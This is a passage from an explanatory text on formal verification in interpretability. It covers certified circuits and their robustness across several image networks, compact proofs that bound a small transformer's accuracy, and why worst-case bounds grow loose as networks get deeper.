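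For patching robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with circuits found by zero and mean ablation.

| Network | Robust after search with zeros | Robust after search with means | Size of certified circuits | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 48 minutes |
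| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 3 minutes |

The percentages leave out circuits for which the verifier ran out of time, including 31% of the CIFAR-10 circuits. The certified circuits for that network also keep 91% of the filters, so we learn very little from them about which parts matter.

The certificate in these experiments is a true worst-case bound, but it covers only slightly altered copies of the clean input, whereas circuit studies of language models usually swap in a different name or sentence. A neuron that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 has almost the same activation on every permitted replacement, so a circuit can leave it out and still pass. Smaller regions of permitted replacements therefore lead to smaller circuits, and if the region contained only the clean image, an empty circuit would pass. On MNIST, certified circuits averaged 23.2 neurons when pixels could change by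 0.05, 17.0 at 0.01 and 11.3 at 0.005.

A certified circuit is not necessarily as small as possible, because removing components one at a time can get stuck on a cancelling pair such as C and D. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that this cannot happen if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. This property holds if both kinds of robustness are certified together, the replacement region includes the whole input region, and any mixture of the network's activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. Li and Janson's objection to mixed activations suggests that the last condition is hard to meet.

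### Turning an explanation into a proof

A proof can also bound how well a whole network performs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP layer. Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 of these models, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

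In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero, average accuracy was 99.93%.

A program can prove a model's accuracy by running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but this soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues used the explanation to write programs that need far fewer operations. Each program calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the model's weights, and the researchers proved separately that the bound is valid for any weights that kind of model could have.

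The shorter programs use *pessimal ablation*. They give an unexplained part the value that hurts performance most, instead of resampling it. If the model would still be right with that value, its answer is guaranteed to be correct. Otherwise the program counts the model as wrong on that input. The table compares the proofs.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
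| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, in the worst order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explanation to avoid checking every set of three | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention pattern and the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 61.0% |

The true accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee weakens because the shorter programs use less information about how the parts of the model fit together and use worst-case values for the rest.

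The bound holds for any weights, so a false explanation produces a weak guarantee rather than the undeserved score it can get in causal scrubbing. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of the same kind, the bound was tighter for models that matched the simplified account of attention more closely. The tightness of the bound can therefore measure how faithful an explanation is.

The guarantee covers accuracy averaged over all inputs. It holds under worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts, but it does not limit how badly the model can do on any particular input.

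*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations of networks. It lists later papers by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025) as part of the same line of work.

### Why bounds loosen with depth

A worst-case bound becomes loose when it treats related quantities as independent. For example, if y can be anything from −1 to 1 and z is 1 or −1, the smallest possible value of y + (−y + 0.1z) is −0.1. Minimising the two terms separately uses y = −1 in the first and y = 1 in the second, which gives a bound of −2.1.

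Gross and colleagues reduce such losses by averaging the second term over z, which gives −y, and moving that average into the first term. The first term becomes 0 and the second becomes 0.1z, so minimising them separately now gives the correct answer. Without this trick, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

The trick works only when researchers know how the parts are related. Much of what remains in a trained network looks like noise, and a proof must allow for that noise combining in the worst possible way. In these one-layer models, the researchers approximated each of several matrices that multiply together to produce the attention pattern. Each approximation had a small error, and the actual error in their product was also small. But the worst-case bound on that error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying out the matrices exactly would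 have avoided the problem but given up part of the saving in computation.

The losses multiply with depth. Suppose every unit in a network adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, in no particular pattern. If each input has an unrelated error of about 0.01, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is also off by about 0.01. A proof that doesn't establish that the errors are unrelated must allow for all of them pushing the sum the same way, which gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. After three such layers, the typical error is still about 0.01, but the bound is 10, and after 12 layers it is 10 billion.

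Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation for why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. As one remedy, they suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about the noise with heuristic estimates of its typical behaviour. Such estimates might scale to deeper networks but would not rule out the worst case.
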